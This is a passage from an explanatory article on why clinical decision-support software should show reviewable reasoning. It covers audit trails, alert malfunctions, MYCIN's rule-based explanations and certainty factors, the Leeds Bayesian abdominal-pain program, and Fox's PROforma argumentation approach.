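# Reviewable reasoning in clinical decision-support systems: why it is needed and how it has been designed

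## What clinical decision-support systems do and why their reasoning should be open to review

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses information about a patient to advise a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Most of the advice is routine, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a reminder that a vaccination is due or a list of possible diagnoses. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces these systems back to the 1970s and estimates that 41% of American hospitals with electronic records also had one in 2013.

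Some clinical decision-support systems apply rules that people have written, usually in the form "if this, then that". In the 1980s such programs were usually called expert systems, meaning programs that reason from an explicit store of specialist knowledge, and designers also built them for law and finance. Other systems rely on statistical patterns in past data, and often nobody can follow how they get from a patient's record to a recommendation. In both cases the software recommends and a person decides, which protects the patient only if that person can tell good advice from bad.

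### One consultation, three ways of giving the advice

In a hypothetical case, a family doctor sees a 71-year-old man whose type 2 diabetes no longer responds to diet alone. Her decision-support system recommends metformin, a standard first drug. Metformin leaves the body through the kidneys, so doctors avoid it in people whose kidneys filter less than about 30 millilitres a minute, because it can build up and, rarely, make the blood dangerously acidic. The man's record shows a filtration rate of 62, but that result is fourteen months old. Six weeks ago, a hospital in another city treated him for a kidney injury and measured a rate of 26, but nobody sent the result to his doctor. The software correctly applied a sound rule to an outdated result, so its advice is wrong.

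If the screen shows only the conclusion, "start metformin", the doctor can compare it with what she would have done anyway, but to check it further she has to work through the record herself. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the same problem with a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either clinicians take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the system adds little, or they accept the advice blindly.

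If the program also gives a score, such as "metformin, suitability 94%", the doctor can rank metformin against the alternatives and check only the low scores closely. That habit would be harmful here, because the program computed the 94% from the old kidney test result of 62. The score would have been lower only if the designers had made the program lower scores for old results, and even then the doctor could not have told from the score that the kidney test was the problem.

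A system that gives the argument for its recommendation might show that the patient has type 2 diabetes, that his blood sugar is above target, and that guidelines favour metformin. It might also show that a kidney filtration rate below 30 would rule the drug out, but that his was 62 when measured fourteen months ago. The doctor can see that this measurement is old without knowing anything about software. She asks whether anything has happened since, learns that he has been in hospital, and orders a blood test.

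She might also not stop. People tend to follow a machine's wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias, and showing reasons could make this worse. J. E. Nicholls, in *Book reviews* (1990), thought that few users would be able to evaluate a system's chain of reasoning, and that showing it would merely make the system seem more correct. Much depends on what the display contains. If the argument had read "kidney function adequate", with no number or date, it would have been the kind of display Nicholls feared.

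Outdated and missing entries are common in patient records. In the focus-group study *User perspectives on an electronic decision-support tool performing comprehensive medication reviews*, physicians and nurses said that outdated medication lists triggered false alerts and kept true ones from appearing. A clinician interviewed for the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described opioids that somebody had long ago recorded as an allergy because they cause itching, so every new opioid order still triggers the warning. Sutton and colleagues cite a vaccination reminder for people who have lost their spleen, which depended on an entry in the patient's problem list. Of the patients whose records contained the word "splenectomy", 71% had no such entry.

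### Explanations, arguments and audit trails

Several terms in this field sound alike but have different meanings. An explanation is any account a system gives of why it produced its advice, whether or not the account is accurate. "Metformin is a standard first drug for type 2 diabetes" would count as an explanation, although this true statement would not have helped the doctor.

An argument is narrower. It gives a reason for or against a conclusion, together with the facts and knowledge that support it. The reader can then dispute the facts separately from the knowledge, as the doctor in the example does by disputing the 62 but accepting the rule about kidneys. Arguments also do not need to include numbers. *Qualitative frameworks for decision support* (Fox and Krause, 1992) describes a comparison of two programs on patients who had one of five gastrointestinal conditions. One program calculated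 with probabilities from a patient database, and the other used rules as crude as "elderly and losing weight, so maybe cancer". Both were right about 70% of the time.

An audit trail is a stored record of inputs, steps and outputs that lets someone reconstruct a past recommendation. Nobody has to read it during the consultation. A year later, it would show that the program used the figure 62 and which version of the rule was running at the time.

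An interpretable model is a predictive model whose own structure a person can read, such as a risk score whose points a nurse can add up by hand. It needs no separate explanation. Many models that learn from data can't be read this way, so designers offer a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the output, often by a second program that estimates which inputs mattered most. In the metformin case, the explanation might list "kidney function" first, which could well lead the doctor to check the old result. It might instead list first an input that had almost no effect. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, and a reader cannot judge it from how sensible the explanation sounds.

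### Who reviews the reasoning, and what for

Reviewable reasoning is set out so that a qualified person can check its data, steps and sources and disagree with any of them. Four kinds of people can use it, but they need different records.

A clinician may have only a minute or so to catch an error before it reaches the patient, so she needs to see the few facts the advice depends on, with their dates. Advice can be wrong even when the data are current. In *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, Prictor (2022) adapts an American case report into a scenario in which every entry in the record is current. A drug database lists alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs with both effects as three separate groups, but a software engineer assumes that the beta-blocker list includes the drugs with both effects. As a result, the system issues an alert recommending a beta-blocker for a patient who is already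 taking one of those drugs after a heart attack. The clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies at home of an overdose three days later. If the alert had shown "no beta-blocker on record" next to the name of the drug he was taking, the clinician would have had a chance to notice the error. Prictor also wants developers to let users see where a system's content comes from and how current it is.

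Investigators may need to review a system's reasoning after it fails, to find the cause. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert that prompts doctors to test two-year-olds for lead abruptly became less frequent in 2009, then stopped, and resumed in 2011. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated the failure in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016). Staff were supposed to log every change to a rule by hand, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, but because of a fault in it, the team could not recover the order and dates of the changes. They eventually had old backup tapes restored, which showed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, on sex and smoking status, and left their values blank, so the rule could never be true. Wright and colleagues estimate that 176,708 alerts failed to appear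 over 850 days, many of them repeats for the same child. They could not establish why the conditions were added, but they guess that an engineer opened the wrong rule.

Patients who are harmed, and their families, want to know who is responsible. Habli and colleagues start from the view of many philosophers that people are morally responsible for an action only if they control it and sufficiently understand it and its likely consequences. A clinician who follows advice she cannot inspect does not fully meet either condition, and they think a patient could reasonably ask why she followed it. She may still be legally liable. Prictor concludes that an Australian court would probably find the clinician in the beta-blocker scenario in breach of her duty, because the software is meant to support her judgement and she is expected to catch its mistakes.

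Overruling the software also carries a risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who do so could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who sees only a score has just a hunch to justify disagreeing, but if she can see that the software relied on a fourteen-month-old kidney test, she can record that in the notes as her reason.

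*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief in which the American Medical Association assigns distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. The association's principle, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the current situation, in which institutions often fail to allocate such duties clearly or to carry them out. Dividing blame fairly in a particular case requires knowing whether the record, the rule or the doctor was at fault, so someone must have kept the evidence.

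The maintainer's job is to correct the system's knowledge. Another of the Boston cases involved an alert reminding doctors to run yearly thyroid tests on patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can upset the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and still triggered alerts, so the number of alerts fell only gradually. One of the investigators discovered the fault by luck in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. Wright and colleagues estimated that 9,774 alerts had been missed. Anyone could have read the rule during those three years, but they would have had to know that code 40 was out of date to spot the error. So maintainers need to watch what a system does as well as inspect its rules. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and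 Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) set out to make that kind of check routine. The need looks common. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, though the sample was small and not representative.

### The requirements of 1990 and 1992

John Fox, a researcher at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, made an early case for review in *Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990). He reported growing concern about catastrophic errors and, worse, about "catastrophes whose causes cannot be established". The lead-screening alert is a mild example. Fox wanted people to be able to establish the reasons for any error and, where practical, a skilled supervisor to have overriding control. This required the decision procedure to be open to examination in seven respects,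 which the metformin case can illustrate.

| What a supervisor should be able to examine | In the metformin case |
|---|---|
| Options: what choices exist | Metformin, another drug, no drug yet |
| Data: information that may bear on the choice | Diagnosis, blood sugar, filtration rate of 62 |
| Assumptions: for example, about the reliability of data | That a fourteen-month-old result still holds |
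| Conclusions: what follows from data and knowledge | The kidneys can cope with metformin |
| Goals: what the decision should achieve | Lower blood sugar without harm |
| Methods: what justifies the current strategy | Follow the guideline, after excluding unsafe drugs |
| Characteristics of specific procedures: when they apply, how reliable and complete they are | Whether the rule checks the age of a test |

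The mistake sits in the row for assumptions. A screen could list the data and the conclusion in full and still leave it out.

A paper from the same year, *Automating assistance for safety critical decisions*, argues for decision procedures that are sound, flexible and accountable to human supervisors and auditors. By 1992 Fox and his colleague Paul Krause had named four requirements. Robustness means that the system makes good recommendations and that its performance declines gracefully when conditions are poor. Flexibility matters because clinicians rarely face one isolated decision; they also have to settle which tests to order and whether they need to decide anything yet. The most useful advice to the doctor in the example would have been "repeat the kidney test". Accountability means that people can establish the reasons for an error clearly enough to assign credit or blame, and that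 a skilled supervisor can intervene. Fox and Krause don't specify whether to achieve this through explanations, audit trails or some other method. Soundness requires a well-developed and justified theory behind the design.

Fox and Krause thought that neither existing tradition met all four requirements. Statistical systems, which weigh the probability of each outcome against its value, had a sound theory and coped well with degraded data, but doctors found it hard to relate the numbers to their own reasons for a decision. Expert systems seemed likely to be intelligible, but they were brittle, meaning that their performance could collapse outside the knowledge their builders had put in, possibly without warning the user. Fox and Krause had an interest in this comparison because they were proposing their own alternative, argumentation, in which a program builds arguments for and against each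 option and then weighs them.

Both papers cite the Boden report, a 76-page book on expert systems by a working party of Britain's Council for Science and Society. Margaret Boden chaired the group, and Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues (1989) published its findings as *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems*. Fox cites it for its calls to restrict unsupervised systems in safety-critical settings, but it seems calmer in its reviewers' accounts. Jim Hawkins, in *Book reviews* (1990), notes that it heavily emphasizes the dangers of systems that act without human involvement, especially military ones, and makes thirteen recommendations on subjects ranging from education to industry standards. Richard Thomas, reviewing it alongside Hawkins, quotes the working party as "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous applications, and regrets that it could not rule out safety-critical uses altogether.

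*Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989) paraphrases what may be the report's most practical contribution, a list of ways in which such a system can fail. The information may be wrong, or the rules unreliable. A term may mean one thing in the program and another to the user. An unexpected input may disrupt the program. Or the people affected may not share the values behind its conclusions. The metformin error is a case of wrong information, and the beta-blocker error is close to a case of mismatched terms. A clash of values is harder to spot than either, because every fact and rule can still be correct. A reviewer will find it only if the system's goals are visible, as Fox asked.

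The opposing view is that doctors are justified in using a system if careful measurement shows it to be accurate and good for patients, even if no one can follow its reasoning. Defenders of this view could add that the amiodarone rule was fully readable throughout the years it failed, and that a graph of how often the alert fired revealed the lead-screening fault.

Fox and Krause replied to this argument that such proof is notoriously hard to get in a field as complex as medicine, so designers need reasons in advance for trusting a decision procedure. Their reply is weaker where someone has run the trial, but it still has some force, because a trial measures how a system performs across many patients, and the metformin program might perform very well by that measure.

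## MYCIN: explaining advice by showing the rules

MYCIN advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Medical and computer science researchers at Stanford University began work on it in 1972, first for bacteria in the blood and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat these illnesses before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work from incomplete evidence. The doctor typed answers to its questions at a terminal and could stop at any question to ask why it was needed.

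### Working backwards from a goal

The team interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as if-then rules. Rule 037 is typical. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives it roughly as follows: if an organism is gram-negative (one of two classes that a standard laboratory dye separates), rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The program had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

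In *Details of the Consultation System*, Edward Shortliffe describes how the first version of MYCIN, which he wrote for his doctorate, used its rules. Every consultation started from one goal rule: if some organism needs treatment, list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To test that condition, the program looked for rules that concluded whether an organism needed treatment. One rule concluded that it did if it was associated with significant disease. The program then had to determine whether this organism was significant, and another rule concluded that it probably was if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule could work out where a sample came from, so the program asked the doctor. Researchers call this backward chaining, because the program starts from the conclusion it is trying to reach and works back to the facts it needs.

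MYCIN reasoned using two procedures that called each other. The first checked a rule's conditions in order and dropped the rule as soon as one failed. When a condition depended on a missing fact, it called the second procedure, which either asked the doctor or used the first procedure to try every rule that could supply the fact. For laboratory results, the program asked the doctor first and tried its rules if the doctor didn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether skin bacteria had contaminated a sample, it tried its rules first. In either case, the program asked nearly every question because it was testing a rule to reach a particular goal.

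### Certainty factors

The specialists seldom said that a conclusion was certain. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, they would tell the team that a finding "suggests" a diagnosis or "lends credence to" it. Most rules therefore carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. Rule 037's factor of 0.8 measures this change in belief, not an 80% chance that the organism belongs to the family.

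Suppose the doctor is sure of every fact in Rule 037 except the one about oxygen, which the program has inferred from another rule with a certainty of 0.8. A rule's conditions are only as certain as the weakest of them, here 0.8, and the program multiplies that by the rule's own factor. The result is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Now suppose a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5. For two supporting rules with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty is

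X + Y(1 − X)

which here gives 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82. The second rule has closed half of the remaining distance to 1. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never passes 1, though it gets close quickly: ten rules with a certainty of only 0.3 each add up to 0.97.

That is reasonable only if the ten rules draw on separate evidence. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, David Heckerman (2016) gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl disaster killed thousands of people. The three reports ought to persuade a listener much less once he learns that they all came from one source, but the formula counts them in full either way. Heckerman showed that the formula agrees exactly with probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, a condition that real evidence rarely meets. Shortliffe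 came to share the criticism, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* he and Heckerman recommend networks built on ordinary probability instead.

The certainty factors also made the advice harder to review. The way a rule was written could change the result. With a factor of 0.5, a single rule "if A or B or C, then D" gives D a certainty of 0.5 when all three conditions hold, whereas three separate rules give 0.875. Some factors also combined how likely an infection was with how dangerous it was. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because that infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who saw the factor on the screen could not tell how much of it was probability and how much was caution. The team knew of these flaws by 1976 but mostly did not fix them, since the program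 was performing well. It also seldom mattered which organism had the highest number, because MYCIN chose drugs to cover a group of likely organisms.

### Asking WHY and HOW

Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which the program, after fourteen questions, asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program restates her question in full to show how it has interpreted it, explains that her answer to its question will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists the conditions it has already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. The second gives the condition not yet established, that the infection did not come from the hospital, and what would follow if that were true.

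The program produced this explanation from a record of its own work, without needing to understand any medicine. The record, which the team called the history tree, listed each goal, the questions the program had asked and the rules it had tried for that goal, and which of those rules had failed and why. When a rule needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, stored beneath the rule. So "hospital-acquired?" sat beneath Rule 037, which sat beneath the goal "category". To answer WHY, the program went one step up the tree to the previous goal and printed it with the rule that linked the two goals. It translated the code into English using stock phrases for each of the 60 or so building blocks of the rule language.

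If the doctor types WHY again, the program moves another step up the tree. It needs the category to identify the organism, and it prints Rule 003, which connects the two. HOW moves down the tree. When the doctor asks how the program concluded that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027, which gave that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and the alternative, that the organism grows only without oxygen, 0.2. When she asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she had answered.

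These answers were faithful, because the program printed the same rules it had just run. They also helped doctors find wrong facts: a doctor who saw that she had answered question 11 incorrectly could type CHANGE 11 and answer it again. William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces another consultation, in which the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. If the doctor answers no, one rule concludes that the patient's immune system is not suppressed, and the next concludes that he has not received corticosteroids, drugs that dampen immunity. Both conclusions are treated as certain. A doctor who had forgotten about the patient's steroid tablets would therefore rule them out without ever seeing steroids mentioned. Typing WHY three times before answering would show her the whole chain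 of rules.

### How good was the advice?

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published in 1979 by Victor Yu, Fagan and colleagues, reports the best-known test of the program. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's files, including at least one each of the bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous kinds. The researchers gave the same written case summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth prescription for each case.

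Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The judges received the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, without being told that one prescriber was a computer. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

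| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
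| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but by only two ratings out of eighty over the best specialist. Yu and colleagues' statistical test for the group shows only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good. It is fair to conclude that the program chose drugs for these cases about as well as specialists did, which was remarkable in 1979. It also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors had covered every treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

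MYCIN's winning score was only 65% because the judges disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four judges had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. When experts are this divided, a doctor has good reason to ask for the argument behind a prescription.

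The study didn't test whether MYCIN's explanations were useful. The judges saw drug names and doses but no rules, and no doctor used the program to treat a patient. The study also included only ten cases, which Yu and colleagues attributed to the work of rating a hundred prescriptions.

### What physicians wanted

Two years later Randy Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, reported a survey of 146 physicians. The physicians rated fifteen statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42, followed by being available at any time and place, at 1.14. The demands that it should never make an error in planning treatment (−0.25) and never make a wrong diagnosis (−0.45) were near the bottom.

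Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gives its advice dogmatically, however accurate it is. The ratings don't quite support this. The statements about accuracy were demands that a program never err, and a doctor who finds that unreasonable may still care a great deal whether it errs 5% or 30% of the time. Nobody asked the physicians to choose between a more accurate program and one that explains itself better.

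The sample leaned towards people interested in the subject. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, taught by researchers who built such systems. The other 61 came from a group of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors who had declined the course, 41% of whom returned the form. Still, the groups of physicians hardly differed in what they demanded. The survey is good evidence that doctors around Stanford wanted explanations, but it doesn't show what an explanation would have to contain.

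### What the rules left out

Clancey learned about the contents of MYCIN's rules by trying to teach with them. He had joined the project in 1975, and his program GUIDON, which was running by early 1979, used the rules to tutor medical students. He was surprised at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. Tutoring had seemed a simple extension because the rules came from experts and the program could already explain itself.

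One MYCIN rule forbade prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. If a student asked why the program had rejected tetracycline for a six-year-old, it could print the rule and the patient's age. This traced the decision to a rule and the facts it was applied to, but did not justify the rule. The justification is that the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this information because the program could reach the right answer without it.

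The omission matters most when a rule ought to be broken. Clancey points out that a doctor who knows the danger is stained teeth can still decide to give tetracycline to a child whose infection might otherwise kill. A doctor who has only the rule cannot weigh the two harms, or tell when the rules are out of date. Some years before Clancey wrote, people in the San Francisco Bay Area began to get a form of meningitis from *Coccidioides*, an organism that patients normally encounter by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried it to the coast. An expert who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN could not diagnose them with its rules.

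Clancey also found that the rules hid the program's diagnostic strategy. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried rules in the order in which the team had entered them, and the rule on alcoholism was number 535 while the rule on steroids was number 543. A doctor who asks in that order may have a reason for doing so. The conditions inside a rule could also mislead. Rule 535 applies only to patients over 17, to stop the program from asking whether a small child drinks alcohol, but anyone reading the rule on the screen might take age for medical evidence.

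His answer was NEOMYCIN, a reorganised version of MYCIN that he began to describe with Reed Letsinger in 1981. It keeps the strategy in separate rules that mention no particular disease, such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". The medical knowledge is arranged in hierarchies that mark, for instance, which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual. So if the program asks whether a patient's defences are weakened, it can explain that it is looking into unusual causes of bacterial meningitis and is starting with a broad question before asking about particular blood counts. Rebuilding the rules this way took many hours with their original authors, who had to help work out what each condition was for.

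The medical justifications were harder to supply. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they followed every day, they often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. It is also unclear where a justification should stop. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, which few doctors need to know. And a justification can be false even when the rule is sound. Medical students once used the phrase "bacteria eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis, but research has discredited that explanation.

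William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached justification with XPLAIN, a system published in 1983 that wrote the advice program itself. He started from an adviser on digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to its poisonous one. The adviser lowered the dose for patients with high blood calcium and could report that it had done so, but not why, because its programmers knew the reason but had not put it into the program. Swartout gave XPLAIN causal facts, for example that high calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. He also gave it general principles, for example that if a finding adds to a drug's toxic effect, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose. XPLAIN combined the two to produce the step that lowers the dose and recorded how it had done so. It used that record to answer when a user asked why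 calcium mattered.

This method supplies much of what Clancey found missing, and the justification cannot diverge from the program because both come from the same source. However, somebody must first write down the causal facts and principles, which may be wrong or incomplete, and the method cannot explain a program written by hand. At Stanford, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a similar prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adjusted its explanations to the user.

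In 1992, Fox and Krause wrote that the idea of making a system intelligible by literally presenting its rules was "now largely discounted", and that a proper explanation usually requires the deeper justification as well. They were promoting argumentation as the successor, but Clancey's findings from inside the MYCIN project support them. Displaying rules also does not reduce brittleness. In a case like the *Coccidioides* infections, the display cannot show the missing rule, and the rules it does show may all look sensible.

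### Why MYCIN never entered routine use

Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described MYCIN as running in a research setting and wrote that it would need further evaluation before routine use. The 1979 study provided part of that evaluation but left open whether practising doctors would accept the program, whether patients would do better, what it would cost and how the law would apply to it.

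The practical obstacles were probably decisive. MYCIN ran on a large shared research computer. Hospitals mostly kept their records on paper, so a doctor had to type in the patient's details, and a consultation could take half an hour. The resulting advice covered one kind of decision, for a limited range of infections. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that future systems replace some task doctors already do, to avoid adding to their work, and be available where doctors normally make decisions.

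*The use of expert systems for toxicology risk prediction* (Parsons and McBurney, 2003) describes another obstacle to expert systems, which was that employees in many organisations saw them as a threat to their jobs. That seems a weaker explanation in MYCIN's case, because the physicians in the 1981 survey did not expect such programs to reduce the need for specialists. They most wanted explanations, and MYCIN gave more of them than almost any program of its time, but explanations did not make it quicker to use. The Stanford group turned to ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment. They reused MYCIN's way of representing knowledge but revised it extensively to try to overcome the barriers that had kept MYCIN out of the clinic.

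## PROforma: advice given as arguments for and against each option

In the 1990s, John Fox's group developed PROforma, a computer language for describing medical decisions and plans of care. A PROforma program shows the doctor a list of options, with the arguments for and against each. Fox wanted PROforma to give readable reasons, as rule-based systems did, and to rest on a theory of decisions, as statistical systems did.

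### The Leeds program for abdominal pain

Some people who come to hospital with sudden abdominal pain need an operation within hours, while others recover without any treatment. F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds wrote a program to help doctors tell them apart. Hasman explains in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the program used the patient's history and physical examination findings to calculate the probability of each of seven conditions. One was "non-specific" pain, for which doctors usually find no cause.

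The program used Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its simplest form, the rule starts from how common each disease is among such patients and multiplies that by how often people with the disease have each of the findings:

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program works out the right-hand side for every disease, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

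The patients in the Leeds trial of 1971 included 85 with appendicitis and 149 with non-specific pain. To keep the calculation short, this example treats these as the only two possible diagnoses and uses invented percentages for the symptoms. The pain moves to the lower right of the abdomen in 70% of people with appendicitis and 14% of those with non-specific pain, and 80% and 40% respectively lose their appetite. For a patient with both symptoms, the weight for appendicitis is 85 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 47.6, and the weight for non-specific pain is 149 × 0.14 × 0.4, or 8.3. The probability of appendicitis therefore rises from 36% before the examination to 47.6 out of 55.9, or 85%.

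The trial covered 304 patients over eleven months. The researchers gave the program findings recorded by a registrar, a mid-ranking hospital doctor, and kept its diagnoses from the surgeons. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the senior doctors recognised 75.

De Dombal's team had taken unusual care over the data. According to Hasman, they checked whether different doctors interpreted each finding the same way and left out those on which doctors disagreed. They also took their frequencies from real patients, and the program performed significantly worse when they tried clinicians' estimates instead.

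The program was less accurate in other hospitals. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a study of 16,737 patients at eight British centres, where the program was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it. Even so, the first doctor to see each patient made the right diagnosis more often, 65.3% of the time compared with 45.6% before the program was introduced. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

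Much of that improvement came from a structured paper form that every doctor in the study had to fill in about the patient. At four of the centres, some doctors used the form without the computer, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who also used the computer reached 64.8%. So the form, which only prompted doctors to ask the right questions and write down the answers, accounted for 11 of the 19 percentage points.

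*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) was much less favourable. In 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, a program of this kind was right 48% to 59% of the time, compared with 65% for the doctors. Sutton concluded that programs using Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. Hasman suggests that such a program might transfer badly because general practitioners send different mixes of patients to different hospitals, which changes the starting probabilities, and because doctors in different places use the same medical terms differently.

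Few hospitals kept the Leeds program in regular use, even where it performed well. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) followed seven health districts in north-west England that introduced it in 1987. Only two still used it routinely after twelve months. The desktop version took five minutes per patient, which Hasman considers far too long for a doctor who sees fifteen or twenty patients a day. He also doubts that doctors would consult it when they already feel sure. In a Dutch study of fracture treatment, junior doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% were correct.

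Fox and Krause objected that a doctor who reads "appendicitis, 85%" in a program's output but suspects something else cannot easily tell what would follow from acting on her own view. The program also cannot revise the list of diseases and relevant findings, which somebody has to fix before it runs. Eight of the 304 Leeds patients had conditions that were not on the list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. Gathering a full set of statistics can take years because some conditions are rare, and the figures from one clinic may not hold in another.

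*Bayes Theorem for the Clinician* (Hall and Round, 1990), however, recommended Bayes' theorem to doctors because it makes explicit every assumption in a diagnosis and how the assumptions combine. A program could indeed print the working for the patient above, showing the doctor that the 70% and the 14% did most to raise the probability. She could then ask where the 14% came from. It would be harder for her to judge whether it should be 20%, whereas most doctors could say at once whether "the pain has moved to the lower right" is true and whether it is a reason to suspect appendicitis.

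### From a symptom to a commitment

Fox called his alternative symbolic decision theory because it reasons mainly with statements instead of numbers. His retrospective on the research, *The CREDO stack*, breaks it into steps. The program forms a goal from its information about the patient, generates options that might meet the goal, builds arguments for and against each option, and combines the arguments to rank the options. It can then commit to one.

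Fox and Krause illustrate the procedure with a young patient, Fred Smith, who has stomach pain after meals and has lost weight. These observations give the program the goal of explaining them. It searches its medical knowledge and finds that either stomach cancer or a stomach ulcer could be the cause. Because there is more than one possible explanation, the program has a decision to make and looks for information that would distinguish them. Its knowledge base shows that age, appetite and an endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera) are relevant.

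Fred's youth is an argument against both cancer and stomach ulcer. It is also an argument for an ulcer of the duodenum, the next part of the gut, because that is more common in young people. The program adds this new option to its list during the reasoning, which the Leeds program could not do. Fred's normal appetite is another argument against cancer. The program orders the endoscopy and suspends the decision until the results arrive a few days later. They are completely negative, so it concludes that there is no physical disease and prescribes antacids for the symptoms.

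The endoscopy made it easy to commit, but often no test is so decisive. For those cases, Fox and Krause suggest waiting until no further information could change the order of the options, or accepting a diagnosis only if it explains all the symptoms. They did not want a program simply to take the highest-scoring option, since a chance run of findings can favour one option and the next result can reverse it. Sometimes the choice does not affect treatment. Stomach and duodenal ulcers cause similar symptoms, but the same drugs treat both, so a doctor can start treatment without knowing which one the patient has. Fox and Krause admit that nobody has a good general account of when a set of arguments ought to persuade.

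Symbolic decision theory began as an informal scheme, and Fox's group then gave it a mathematical basis, the Logic of Argument. Each argument has three parts:

knowledge + patient data ⊢ (claim, grounds, strength)

The sign ⊢ means that a reasoner can derive what is on the right from what is on the left. The claim might be that Fred has stomach cancer. The grounds are the facts, general knowledge and assumptions that lead to the claim, and the program stores them with it. The strength can be a number, but in Fred's case it is only a plus if the argument raises belief in the claim or a minus if it lowers it.

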